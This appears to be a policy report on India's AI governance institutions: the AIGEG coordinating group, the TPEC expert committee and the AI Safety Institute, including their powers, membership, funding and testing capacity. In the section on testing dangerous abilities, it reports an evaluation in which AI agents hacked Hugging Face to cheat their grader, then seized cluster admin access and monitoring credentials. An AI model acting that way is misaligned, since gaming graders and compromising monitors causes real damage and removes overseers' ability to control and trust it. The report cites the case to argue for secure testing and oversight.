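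"Pilot" would be a reasonable result. The bank could start with balance enquiries in Hindi and English, measure how often the system gives wrong answers, and train some of its agents for other work before going further. But MeitY has not said how to combine the four criteria, and "defer" would be just as defensible if one clear failure is enough to defer a project. That rule would defer many uses, because few Indian employers have a retraining programme ready. If good data can instead make up for a lack of alternative jobs, the fourth criterion may never change a decision.

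The result also depends on how the bank uses the software. Suppose it kept all 2,000 agents and gave them the same system to draft replies. An agent who speaks the customer's language could correct a poor draft, and nobody would lose a job immediately. The group could then reasonably choose "deploy". Over time, however, the bank might hire fewer new agents because the existing ones work faster. In the Survey's American results, employment similarly held up but responded less to growth. The group would have to revisit its classification, because this effect would not be visible on the first day.

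The memorandum does not require the bank to wait. If the AIGEG chose "defer" and the bank went ahead, only the RBI or another authority with its own powers could intervene, and only if the bank had broken a rule that the authority enforces. Replacing call-centre staff with software does not in itself break banking rules. The group might not know about the project. The Survey had suggested transparency reports and product registrations so that the government could track how fast AI was spreading, but MeitY included neither in the terms of reference.

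The government has more influence over projects it pays for. Officials told Aryan in April that they expected the group to steer most funding towards a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. A "deploy" label could be valuable to a start-up that depends on public money, and a "defer" label could end its project, but a large private bank could ignore both. The scheme would therefore probably shape public programmes first, although the Survey's main concern was private companies cutting white-collar jobs.

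The "defer" category also fits poorly with the Guidelines. All other things being equal, the Guidelines put innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", while the Survey puts sequencing ahead of speed. The two approaches are compatible as long as the categories are advisory. If a regulator required a "deploy" label before a product could launch, the label would become the kind of mandatory approval that Ravindran's committee had warned against.

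### The dispute over the missing regulators

Soon after MeitY announced the group, IAPP called the exclusion of regulators a notable gap that had led to public discussion and raised questions about how comprehensive the structure was. Its examples were TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the RBI and SEBI, all of them on the committee's suggested list. The criticism is stronger because the government's own stated aim for the group includes regulators. Vikaspedia, an official information portal, gives that aim in *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* as aligning the actions of "ministries, departments, regulators and advisory bodies".

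The government answers that a coordinating group need not include everyone it coordinates. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* says the group will bring faster coordination and clearer decisions, and that regulators will keep their roles in their own domains. The group's size supports this answer, because adding the seven regulators and similar bodies on the committee's list would have made it a group of 17. Insurers, drug makers and others could then have asked why their regulators were missing.

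Independence is a better reason to keep regulators outside the group, though the government has not offered it. Parliament gave the RBI, SEBI and the Competition Commission their own powers partly so that ministers would not decide individual cases. If the head of the Competition Commission served under a minister who was promoting a particular AI company, investigating that company could become awkward. Regulators outside the group can more easily refuse a political request.

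India has not usually taken this argument that far, however. The finance minister chairs the Financial Stability and Development Council, and the heads of the RBI and SEBI sit on it. They discuss common problems but still make their own regulatory decisions. The AIGEG could work the same way, particularly as it cannot give regulators orders.

Some of the missing regulators are indirectly connected to the group through members that work with them. The Department of Telecommunications works with TRAI, the finance ministry with the RBI and SEBI, and MeitY with the Data Protection Board. The Competition Commission, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the University Grants Commission have no such connection, because the ministries they fall under (corporate affairs, health and education) are not members either. The three sectors that officials wanted to fund first, healthcare, education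 and agriculture, have no representative in the group. The committee had not suggested one for agriculture.

A retired senior civil servant made a broader case against the group in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). He objected that it leaves out the defence and education ministries and has no permanent members from industry or academia. His main complaint was that the group lacks the authority to make a ministry change its training programmes or to overturn a purchase that commits the government to automation at the expense of jobs. He wanted a council under the Prime Minister to set strategy and settle disputes between ministries, with an enlarged AIGEG to carry out its decisions.

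He was right that the group lacks power, and a Prime Minister can settle disputes between ministries more easily than an IT minister can. But such a council would also need a law before it could give orders to private companies, and the Prime Minister has even less time for AI than Vaishnaw. Permanent seats for industry would create a different problem, because companies would help decide how the government treats their own products. MeitY instead gave industry and academia an advisory role on the TPEC, which lets the group use their knowledge without giving them a say in its decisions.

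His point about education applies even more strongly to employment, which critics have discussed less. Three of the AIGEG's nine tasks concern jobs, yet neither the Ministry of Labour and Employment nor the ministry responsible for skills is a member. The Chief Economic Adviser can analyse how AI affects employment, but he does not run job centres or training schemes. If the group finds that automation will harm call-centre workers in two cities, it will have to ask non-member ministries to act.

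The missing regulators matter less for the ten-year roadmap, which economists and ministries can draft, than for holding companies accountable and finding gaps in the law. Regulators receive complaints, inspect companies and know which rules fail in practice. The Survey also favoured keeping oversight with sectoral regulators over passing a single general AI law, so both documents that MeitY drew on depend on regulators that it left out.

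EconoTimes reported that Vaishnaw now thinks AI's risks warrant a law. If he goes ahead with it, someone will have to work out how it fits with the existing powers of the RBI, SEBI and the other regulators. MeitY could include these regulators without enlarging the group by amending the memorandum so that each one attends when the agenda involves its field.

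## Who sits on the expert committee, and what can it do?

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) has six members: the secretary of MeitY as chair, two professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology, and one representative each from three industry associations. It advises the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), but it cannot make policy or compel anyone to give it information. MeitY had not published any of the committee's advice by early December 2026.

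### The committee that the drafters wanted

The drafters of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* wanted a small group of experts who would give the coordinating group the knowledge to do its job. They suggested five fields of experience:

- research and development in frontier technologies
- engineering, machine learning and data science
- the law and policy of emerging technologies
- public administration, whether from serving or retired officials
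- national security, including police work

The Guidelines offered these as examples, so MeitY did not have to fill a seat for each. The experts would brief the group on new AI capabilities, possible risks and regulatory gaps, AI policy in other countries, and India's diplomacy on AI governance.

The guidelines also suggest that the TPEC could help the group with rules on content authentication. It could work with law enforcement agencies and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on reports of AI incidents, and together they would decide how to use the reports to develop risk frameworks for critical infrastructure such as telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. A machine learning professor could explain why a model failed at a power station, but someone with police or intelligence experience would be better at judging whether an attacker caused the failure.

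### Who MeitY appointed

The only two people named in MeitY's memorandum of 13 April 2026 are Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who led the drafting of the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, a computer scientist and the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The secretary of MeitY chairs the committee. S. Krishnan still held that post on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

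The other three seats belong to industry associations, whose fields Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes:

- The National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM) represents the software and services industry.
- The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which NASSCOM set up, focuses on data protection and cybersecurity.
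- The Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT) represents makers of electronics and IT hardware.

The memorandum does not name the associations' representatives or require them to know anything about AI. The AI Governance Guidelines had called for experts with experience in particular fields. An association's representative may well be an expert, but is also there to speak for its members.

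| Field suggested in the Guidelines | Relevant members | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier research and development | Ravindran and Moona, whose institutes both do AI research | Yes |
| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran and Moona | Yes |
| Law and public policy | Ravindran and Krishnan have worked on AI policy; no named lawyer | Policy only |
| Public administration | Krishnan | Yes |
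| National security and law enforcement | DSCI works on cybersecurity; no named security or police specialist | Barely |

The lack of a lawyer is the more serious omission, because one of the committee's tasks is to find gaps in regulation, which requires knowing what the present rules cover. An engineer can explain how a chatbot produces a defamatory answer, but whether the developer is liable depends on the wording of the Information Technology Act and how courts have interpreted it.

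MeitY has put lawyers on such committees before. The committee that wrote the Guidelines included Rahul Matthan, a partner in a law firm. Another MeitY committee on which Ravindran served included a legal representative, someone from the ministry's cyber laws division, and the director of the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, according to *Advisory Activities*, a page from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras. An industry association could send a lawyer to the TPEC, but that lawyer would have to consider the interests of the association's members. Krishnan can also consult MeitY's legal staff, though they work for him.

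The TPEC's lack of a security specialist matters less to the AIGEG, which has a member from the National Security Council Secretariat. That official can raise security concerns when the AIGEG makes decisions, but does not sit on the TPEC, which prepares the advice. The work on incident reports would suffer most, since police and technical experts were expected to do it together.

The committee has no economist either. The AI Governance Guidelines did not call for one, because the coordinating group they proposed had no economic mandate. MeitY gave the AIGEG three tasks concerning jobs on the day it set up the TPEC, but it kept the committee's remit as the Guidelines had worded it. IANS reported that the government still expects the committee to take account of India's socio-economic priorities. The Chief Economic Adviser can help the AIGEG with this, but the TPEC has to judge the economic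 effects of a new technology without an economist of its own.

Industry associations hold half the seats. Including them makes sense because the Guidelines rely heavily on voluntary measures, and the associations know which ones companies could realistically adopt. They are less well placed to identify regulatory gaps, because reporting a gap may mean recommending new obligations for the companies that fund them.

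DAU and RegHorizon (2025) warned of this kind of problem in their joint response to the January 2025 draft. They feared regulatory capture, in which regulated organisations gain too much influence over the rules, and thought it could lead to preferential treatment for AI projects run by the government or large technology companies. They proposed an oversight body with representatives from academia, industry and civil society. The TPEC has members from academia and industry but none from a consumer group, a trade union or a digital rights organisation. It is also purely advisory, so broader membership alone would not have made it the oversight body they wanted.

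MeitY has not announced any additional members since April. It could add a lawyer and a police specialist with a short amendment to the memorandum, and the committee would still be small.

### The secretary's two roles

Krishnan chairs the TPEC and is also the member-convener of the AIGEG, which the TPEC advises. He therefore helps prepare the advice and sits with the ministers and officials who receive it. His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the AIGEG and approved the memorandum creating the TPEC. These arrangements are consistent with the Guidelines, which leave it to MeitY to set up the committee, do not suggest a chair, and expressly allow serving officials as members.

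The arrangement could save time. If the experts learn that a new model can find serious flaws in banking software, they can tell Krishnan, and he can ask Vaishnaw to call an AIGEG meeting the same day. An outside chair would first have to get the ministry's attention, and an official who had not heard the discussion would decide how urgent the warning was. Krishnan also knows which decisions are coming up, so he can ask for advice while it is still useful.

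This would be especially helpful with legislation. Krishnan told reporters in July 2026 that his ministry could prepare a draft AI law at the official level, according to The Pioneer. If the TPEC finds that existing law does not cover the developers of general-purpose models, its chair can pass the finding directly to the officials who would draft the law.

But Krishnan could also keep unwelcome advice from reaching the rest of the AIGEG, because the memorandum does not give the other five members a right to address the group themselves or to attach a dissenting note. The memorandum's distribution list suggests that MeitY keeps close control of the committee. It includes the TPEC's members and several offices inside the ministry, but none of the AIGEG's members from other parts of government.

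The data-sharing handbook that Krishnan launched in October is a practical example. It concerns the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, a system meant to let developers train models on personal data with people's permission and technical privacy protections. The Guidelines favour the idea but warn that privacy tools can make models perform worse on some benchmarks, and that the system has only a limited role in controlling harm after training. They call for a review of these trade-offs before India adopts the system.

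The TPEC would be a sensible choice for that review. Ravindran and Moona could assess the loss of performance, and DSCI knows about data protection. But its chair would be the official who presented the handbook to the public. Even if he welcomed criticism, the other members would know that a negative report would embarrass him and his ministry.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He was writing about the UN's scientific panel on AI, but the point also applies to the TPEC. Because Krishnan chairs the committee, its advice is unlikely to ignore political realities. Its freedom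 from political influence is less clear, because MeitY chose the members, can replace them with another memorandum, and runs the committee.

The AIGEG has other sources of advice. The Principal Scientific Adviser and the Chief Economic Adviser are both members and can question what MeitY tells them, but they can't question advice they don't know about.

MeitY could have kept most of the speed without giving the secretary both roles. An outside expert could chair the TPEC while Krishnan attended its meetings and took urgent matters to the AIGEG. Ravindran would be an obvious candidate for chair, although he would have a smaller conflict of interest because he would be looking for gaps in a framework he helped write. Sending the experts' written advice to all ten AIGEG members at once would be even simpler and would make the advice much harder to withhold.

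### What the terms of reference allow

The TPEC has six terms of reference:

1. Give the group the expertise it needs to work effectively.
2. Brief it on nationally important questions of AI policy.
3. Advise on new and emerging AI capabilities.
4. Identify possible risks and gaps in regulation.
5. Follow AI policy and governance around the world.
6. Advise on India's AI diplomacy.

The first two terms describe the committee's general purpose, and the other four are the briefing subjects from the Guidelines, nearly unchanged. MeitY left out the work on content authentication and incident reports, but the AIGEG could still ask for it under the first term. MeitY also dropped the word "regular", which the Guidelines' chart of institutions uses for the briefings. The memorandum sets no schedule for meetings or briefings.

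None of the six terms lets the committee demand information. If a developer's tests show that its model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can refuse the TPEC's request for the results. MeitY could not have granted the power to compel disclosure in a memorandum, because only a law can force a private company to hand over documents. It could have instructed its own divisions to share what they have, but it did not. The memorandum also gives the committee no staff or budget. The committee was expected to draw on the AISI's risk assessments, so the quality of its advice will depend a good deal on the institute.

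The committee also has no duty to publish its advice, and the AIGEG has no duty to respond to it. Companies may be more open about the weaknesses of their products if the advice is confidential, and publishing a detailed account of how to attack a power grid would be reckless. But most advice on regulatory gaps is not that sensitive. A published summary would let other lawyers and engineers correct mistakes, and would show whether the government had followed its experts or the industry's representatives. Citizens can request official records under the Right to Information Act, but they would first need to know what to ask for, and the Act has exemptions.

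The sixth term, on diplomacy, is an odd fit for the members MeitY chose, none of whom is a diplomat. The Ministry of External Affairs is also not a member of the AIGEG. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee said it was surprised that India had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy, and asked for one along with a new coordination body, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). The TPEC can tell the government what other countries are doing about AI, but without a written strategy its members have less guidance in advising what India should seek in negotiations.

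NeGD's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* calls the committee a "standing" advisory body, meaning it continues to exist between assignments. This partly addresses the fear of the retired civil servant in ThePrint that academics and companies would get only "sporadic consultation". The TPEC gives them a permanent place, but it has no obligation to meet, so consultation could still be sporadic.

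### Meetings and papers

Tech Observer reported in April that MeitY had not announced the committee's first meetings or its priorities. The ministry has since published no minutes, papers or recommendations from the TPEC. The experts may have met in private or advised Krishnan informally, but the memorandum would not require them to disclose this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is active.

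In April, IAPP expected the TPEC's work to shape how India regulates AI and what companies must do to comply. The government has had good reason to consult it since then, because Krishnan's call for a separate AI law and Vaishnaw's promised consultation paper both depend on a judgement about regulatory gaps. The ministry has not credited the TPEC with a recommendation on the law in its published decisions or announcements.

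The delay to that paper is an even clearer case for expert advice, since MeitY attributed it to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times. The TPEC's third term of reference is to advise on new capabilities, and Ravindran and Moona are well qualified to do so. MeitY has not published any assessment by them of what the new models can do or how the planned rules should change.

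## What is the AI Safety Institute meant to do, and what has it built?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is supposed to give India its own means of studying AI risks, testing AI systems and drafting technical standards. By October 2026 the government had 13 research projects in this field but had not yet formally constituted the institute, so the AISI had probably not tested any leading model.

### How the institute came about

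Safety institutes test AI models for risk and develop ways to measure it. More than twenty countries endorsed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. India joined the summit's ministerial statement, which researchers at the Carnegie Endowment saw as a sign of political interest in a national institute.

The plan was still vague in December 2024, when Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. Jitin Prasada's written reply, published as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covered India's AI rankings and the progress of the IndiaAI Mission but answered neither question. He confirmed that the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international organisations on the institute's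 scope and operating model.

The announcement followed at the end of January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the Mission would incubate the institute on a "hub and spoke model". The hub is a central office that sets the work and divides it among the spokes, partner organisations that do most of it. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited applications from universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Each partner would set up a dedicated "cell", and the hub would assign it tasks according to its expertise.

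This design suits a country whose AI researchers already work at dozens of universities. A cell in Guwahati could test how a chatbot handles Assamese, so the hub wouldn't need to hire Assamese speakers in Delhi. But a professor who runs a cell also has to teach and publish, and may have little interest in repeating the same test on every new version of a model. Confidentiality is also harder to protect, because a developer might give one secure laboratory access to an unreleased model but hesitate to give it to a dozen campuses, especially if some of the other partners are its competitors.

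The organisations known to be working in this field are those with project grants from the Mission, including several Indian Institutes of Technology. Most of these grants predate the call for partners, so an organisation with a grant is not necessarily a partner of the AISI. The Mission's managers speak for the AISI. Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY, did so in October 2026.

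### Does it exist yet?

Official descriptions of the institute's status contradict each other. IndiaAI said in its 2025 call for partners that the institute "has been established", and Krishnan wrote much the same in the Guidelines that November. Yet in July 2026, Prasada told Parliament in answer to another question that it "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Shrivastava said on 7 October that the Mission intended to fund more safety projects after the institute was formally constituted. A week earlier, Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

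The statements are easier to reconcile if "institute" can mean either a programme or an organisation. The programme has existed since early 2025, with a mandate, a call for partners and a set of grants, but an organisation with its own formal standing had yet to be set up in October 2026. The official backgrounder of February 2026, which counted the AISI among the new institutions, was therefore more accurate than it first appears.

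### The functions and what they require

The Guidelines give the institute ten functions, covering research, testing, draft standards, advice, training and international representation. IndiaAI's earlier, narrower mandate covered research on tools and benchmarks, frameworks for Indian conditions, training, and preparing for the next generation of AI. It did not mention testing particular models. Ravindran's committee added that demanding job to an institute the Mission had designed mainly to develop tools and frameworks.

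| Function | Staff needed | Computing power | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Machine learning researchers, mostly at partner universities | High if they retrain models, otherwise modest | Models that anyone can download are often enough |
| Testing | Evaluators, language speakers, subject experts, security engineers | Low through a developer's own service, high if the institute runs the model | Depends on the risk; some tests need a version without safeguards |
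| Draft standards | Engineers who know how standards bodies work | Low | Enough different models to check that a standard is workable |
| Advice | Specialists who can answer a regulator quickly | Low | Needed when the question concerns a particular product |
| Training | Teachers and course writers | Low | Public versions |
| International representation | A few senior scientists and officials | Enough for joint tests | The versions that other institutes are testing |

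Testing is the most expensive of these, mainly because of the people it requires. Suppose the AISI wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in ten Indian languages. It writes 500 questions, has them translated, and collects 5,000 answers. If two doctors each read every answer at a rate of 40 an hour, they need 250 hours between them, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person, and the developer may have replaced the model before they finish.

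Even this test would miss moderate differences. If 2% of the Hindi answers and 4% of the Santali answers were dangerous, the counts would be 10 and 20 out of 500. If answers in both languages were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in sixteen. To be confident that Santali speakers were getting worse advice, the institute would need more questions and more doctors who read Santali.

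Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Mission's subsidised national facility has more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, according to the February 2026 official summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Collecting 5,000 answers would take a tiny fraction of that capacity. The committee also recommended making computing power and evaluation data available for safety testing, so the institute should not have to buy its own.

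To test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, testers have to switch off a model's safeguards, because a public chatbot may refuse to attempt an attack even if it could carry one out. They then need another way to contain the model.

*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents worked on nearly 900 security puzzles. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research, in around five days. They attacked it to find out how their automated grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Days later, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters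 and the credentials for the tool meant to monitor security there. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

A university cell with a small grant should not attempt a test that one of the richest AI companies can lose control of. The AISI would need an isolated network, monitoring that the tested model cannot access, and staff on duty throughout such tests. It would make more sense to build one such facility at the hub and leave tests of language, bias and everyday reliability to the partners. The cheating is also a reason to keep human graders, though they are slow, to check the automated ones.

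### The thirteen projects

The Mission chose its projects in two rounds under its Safe and Trusted AI programme, which also houses the institute. It had selected the first eight by December 2024, before it announced the AISI. Prasada's reply to O'Brien lists them.

| Subject | Organisations | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make generative models "forget" chosen data |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Create artificial data that reduces bias |
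| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in health care systems |
| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Train models without exposing personal data |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
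| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk in language models |

Machine unlearning is an example of how such research could help a regulator. Suppose a developer has trained a model on hospital records it had no right to use. Deleting the files does not remove what the model has learned from them, and training a new model from scratch is expensive. Unlearning methods are designed to remove the influence of those records from the finished model. A data protection authority could order a developer to use them, but only if someone had a reliable way to check that the model had lost the information.

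The Telecommunication Engineering Centre takes part in three of the eight projects and is one of the two bodies that would turn the AISI's drafts into final standards. So a fairness test that the Centre's engineers helped develop has a better chance of becoming a standard than one developed without them.

The Mission called for second-round proposals in December 2024 and received more than 400. An expert committee chose five, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. They include work on deepfake detection, bias audits and resilience testing. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but with so many submitted, a shortage of interested researchers is probably not what is holding the institute back.

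A year later, Shrivastava gave the total as thirteen projects, the sum of the earlier eight and five, so the Mission had apparently added none in the meantime. He linked further grants to the institute being formally set up, so the delay in doing that was also holding up the research.

Official accounts from 2026 mostly describe the selected projects as work in progress. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that tools and frameworks "are being developed". The projects focus mainly on bias, privacy, explainability and deepfakes. These are real problems for Indian users, but judging by their titles, none of the first eight projects would measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or evade human control.

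Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, was blunter at the conference where Shrivastava spoke. He said India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", and that no models used benchmarks developed independently in India. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, or successive versions of one model. Indian universities can write such tasks, so his first claim may depend on what he counts as a safety benchmark. The second is harder to dismiss, because a benchmark only becomes useful when developers or regulators adopt it, and persuading them to do that is a job for a national institute. IndiaAI included benchmarks in the AISI's mandate in 2025.

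### The AI Impact Summit

The AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026, was an obvious occasion for the institute to present finished work. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the summit's seven themes, each of which had its own international working group. The Press Information Bureau described the theme's aim as AI systems based on transparency, accountability and shared safeguards. A preparatory event on the same subject took place in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), the Mission and CeRAI were the hosts.

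SuperKalam (2026), a study site for civil service candidates, lists two documents among the summit's results: the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a Guidance Note on AI Governance. Both can influence what companies do, but neither is a test result or a tool that a regulator could use. The AISI could make the commitments more valuable by checking whether companies keep them, which would again require access to the companies' models.

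### Has it tested a leading model?

Neither Prasada, in ANI's account of his July reply, nor Shrivastava, in his reported October remarks, mentioned a completed test of any model, Indian or foreign. Both had good reason to mention one, since Prasada was listing the Mission's achievements, down to the number of fellowships in Tamil Nadu, and Shrivastava was arguing that India deserved a place in international talks on AI safety. The institute could have done confidential work, but it is unlikely to have tested a leading model while it was still waiting for its formal start.

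The AISI does not need anyone's permission to start testing models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download these and run the model on their own machines. The institute could repeat tests on these models as often as it liked and remove safeguards where necessary. It could buy access to closed models like any other customer. That would be enough to measure the quality of medical advice in Santali, for example, but the developer could change the model during the test, and the institute could not remove the safeguards.

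The AISI would need an agreement with the developer to examine a closed model in depth or before its release. Britain's institute has obtained early access to several American models this way, without a law that forces companies to cooperate. Companies benefit because skilled government testers may find weaknesses that their own staff have missed. India can offer rare expertise in its languages and in forms of prejudice such as those based on caste. Its very large number of users also gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

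India's one known attempt to get special access to a restricted model was meant to test the country's digital infrastructure rather than the model. In July 2026 a senior official said that India was talking to the United States about joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The government wanted to use the company's AI to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and India could benefit from this without learning much about the model's own risks. The talks are still relevant to the AISI because India needed a company's cooperation and was also negotiating with Washington. Access to the most capable American models may now depend on diplomacy, which MeitY or the foreign ministry would have to conduct on the institute's behalf.

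Indian models should be easier to test. The Mission supports start-ups that are building them, and it could make AISI testing a condition of future funding by adding a clause to the grant agreement, without a new law.

### Money and staff

The Safe and Trusted AI programme has a five-year budget of 20.46 crore rupees (about 205 million), according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. That is roughly 0.2% of the Mission's budget. The sum dates from March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the Mission. This was ten months before IndiaAI announced the institute and twenty months before the Guidelines gave it a larger role and called for "adequate resources".

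The budget also has to pay for the 13 project grants. If they used all of it, each would average less than 16 million rupees, and nothing would be left for a hub, a director or a secure test facility. The AISI can borrow processors from the Mission's computing programme, and partner universities already pay their professors. But evaluators, security engineers and doctors who grade answers would have to be paid from this budget unless the government enlarges it.

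In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The 205 million rupees that India's Cabinet approved were then worth about £2 million, so Britain's starting budget was about fifty times larger. Salaries are lower in India, but even if the same money hired four times as many people there, Britain could still have paid for about twelve times as much work. The two institutes also had different purposes. Britain wanted to examine the most advanced models before their release, while India's Cabinet was budgeting for research projects and guidelines. The Guidelines have since asked the AISI to do some of what Britain's institute does, which makes the budgets relevant to compare.

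The British institute employs its own researchers, many of whom came from AI companies and universities, whereas partner organisations would employ most of the people who work for India's AISI under the hub-and-spoke plan. That saves money, but the hub still needs enough experts of its own to judge the quality of its partners' tests.

### International role

Ten governments, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. India, which had no institute at the time, was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects their main joint work, running the same tests in several countries and comparing methods. The Guidelines call for the AISI to work with bodies of this kind.

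Joint testing would suit India. Safety training can work less well in languages for which developers have little data, and partner cells could supply questions and graders in languages that no other member covers. In exchange, Indian researchers would learn methods that took other institutes years to develop. But the AISI would need permanent staff who could commit to a testing schedule, and an institute without a formal constitution cannot easily provide them.

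Political talks on AI safety were moving ahead without India in autumn 2026. In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava responded that safety rules should come from a consultation that includes India, as a leader of the Global South, and other countries. The *Hindustan Times* opinion piece argued for the institute on similar grounds, warning that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for developing countries. India's size alone may get it into such talks, and its own test results would give its negotiators evidence to use there.

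### Should it have more resources or legal powers?

Demands for stronger oversight grew in the second half of 2026. In August, Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called the most advanced AI systems a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and urged India to improve its ability to evaluate such systems.

Ravindran led the committee that wrote the Guidelines, so his view carries particular weight. In their September article, he and Joshi defend the governance framework as thoughtfully designed, but argue that India still needs "experts whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". His committee had asked the AISI to do almost the same thing ten months earlier. They also call for tiered rules on access to AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, which go further than the Guidelines' largely voluntary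 approach.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, wants the testing backed by law. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), he proposed an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of an unsafe model. Less risky uses would stay under voluntary standards. He thought India needed this even before it built its own frontier models, because foreign models may discriminate by caste, religion, accent or income in ways that foreign tests overlook. His company would presumably benefit from compulsory testing, but that does not invalidate his point about caste.

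Ministry sources said in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) that the incidents gave India no reason to slow its work on AI, because it concentrated on applications. They added that the government was concerned about safety and that such incidents already had to be reported. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly considered adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences a more immediate concern for India than the dangers of the most advanced systems.

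This reply is a stronger argument against a pause than against a testing institute. Many Indian applications run on foreign models, so a flaw in the model becomes a flaw in the application. A duty to report helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents had done, and an Indian company that only rents a model would see much less.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, argued in the same *Business Standard* article as Padmanabhuni that a general AI law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinational companies, because India mostly deploys other countries' models. He would keep rules for models voluntary and make them binding where organisations use AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would reconsider if an Indian lab began training frontier models, or if a deployed system caused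 systemic harm.

Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe disagree about legal powers and whom the law should bind, but both want India to be able to test AI independently. Mangalwedhe considers this more urgent than another set of principles, so his objection does not weaken the case for giving the AISI more money and staff.

If a bank used a foreign model to screen loan applications, the RBI could, under Mangalwedhe's approach, require the bank to prove that the system does not discriminate. The AISI could test the finished product without needing anything from the foreign developer. If enough banks had to pass, they would start asking developers for better evidence before buying. But the test would only cover lending. It could not establish whether the same model would help a criminal attack the bank's network, and no Indian bank could find that out either. Finding out requires access to the model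 itself, and if a developer refuses a voluntary request, only the law can force it to grant that access.

Even then, the AISI would not have to become a regulator. Developers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them, and scientists who also handle enforcement would spend much of their time on legal disputes. Parliament could instead let an existing authority order a test and have the AISI carry it out. The institute would keep its advisory role, and a company could no longer avoid testing by declining to take part.

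The government has not said which approach it prefers. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) were divided over whether voluntary measures would be enough, after Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper and said that industry would play a key role in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Industry can help write tests, but Padmanabhuni had warned two weeks earlier that industry bodies cannot provide independent accountability on their own. The delayed paper would be the natural place for MeitY to propose who may order a test and how the AISI would pay for it.

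## How do the bodies relate to the IndiaAI Mission?

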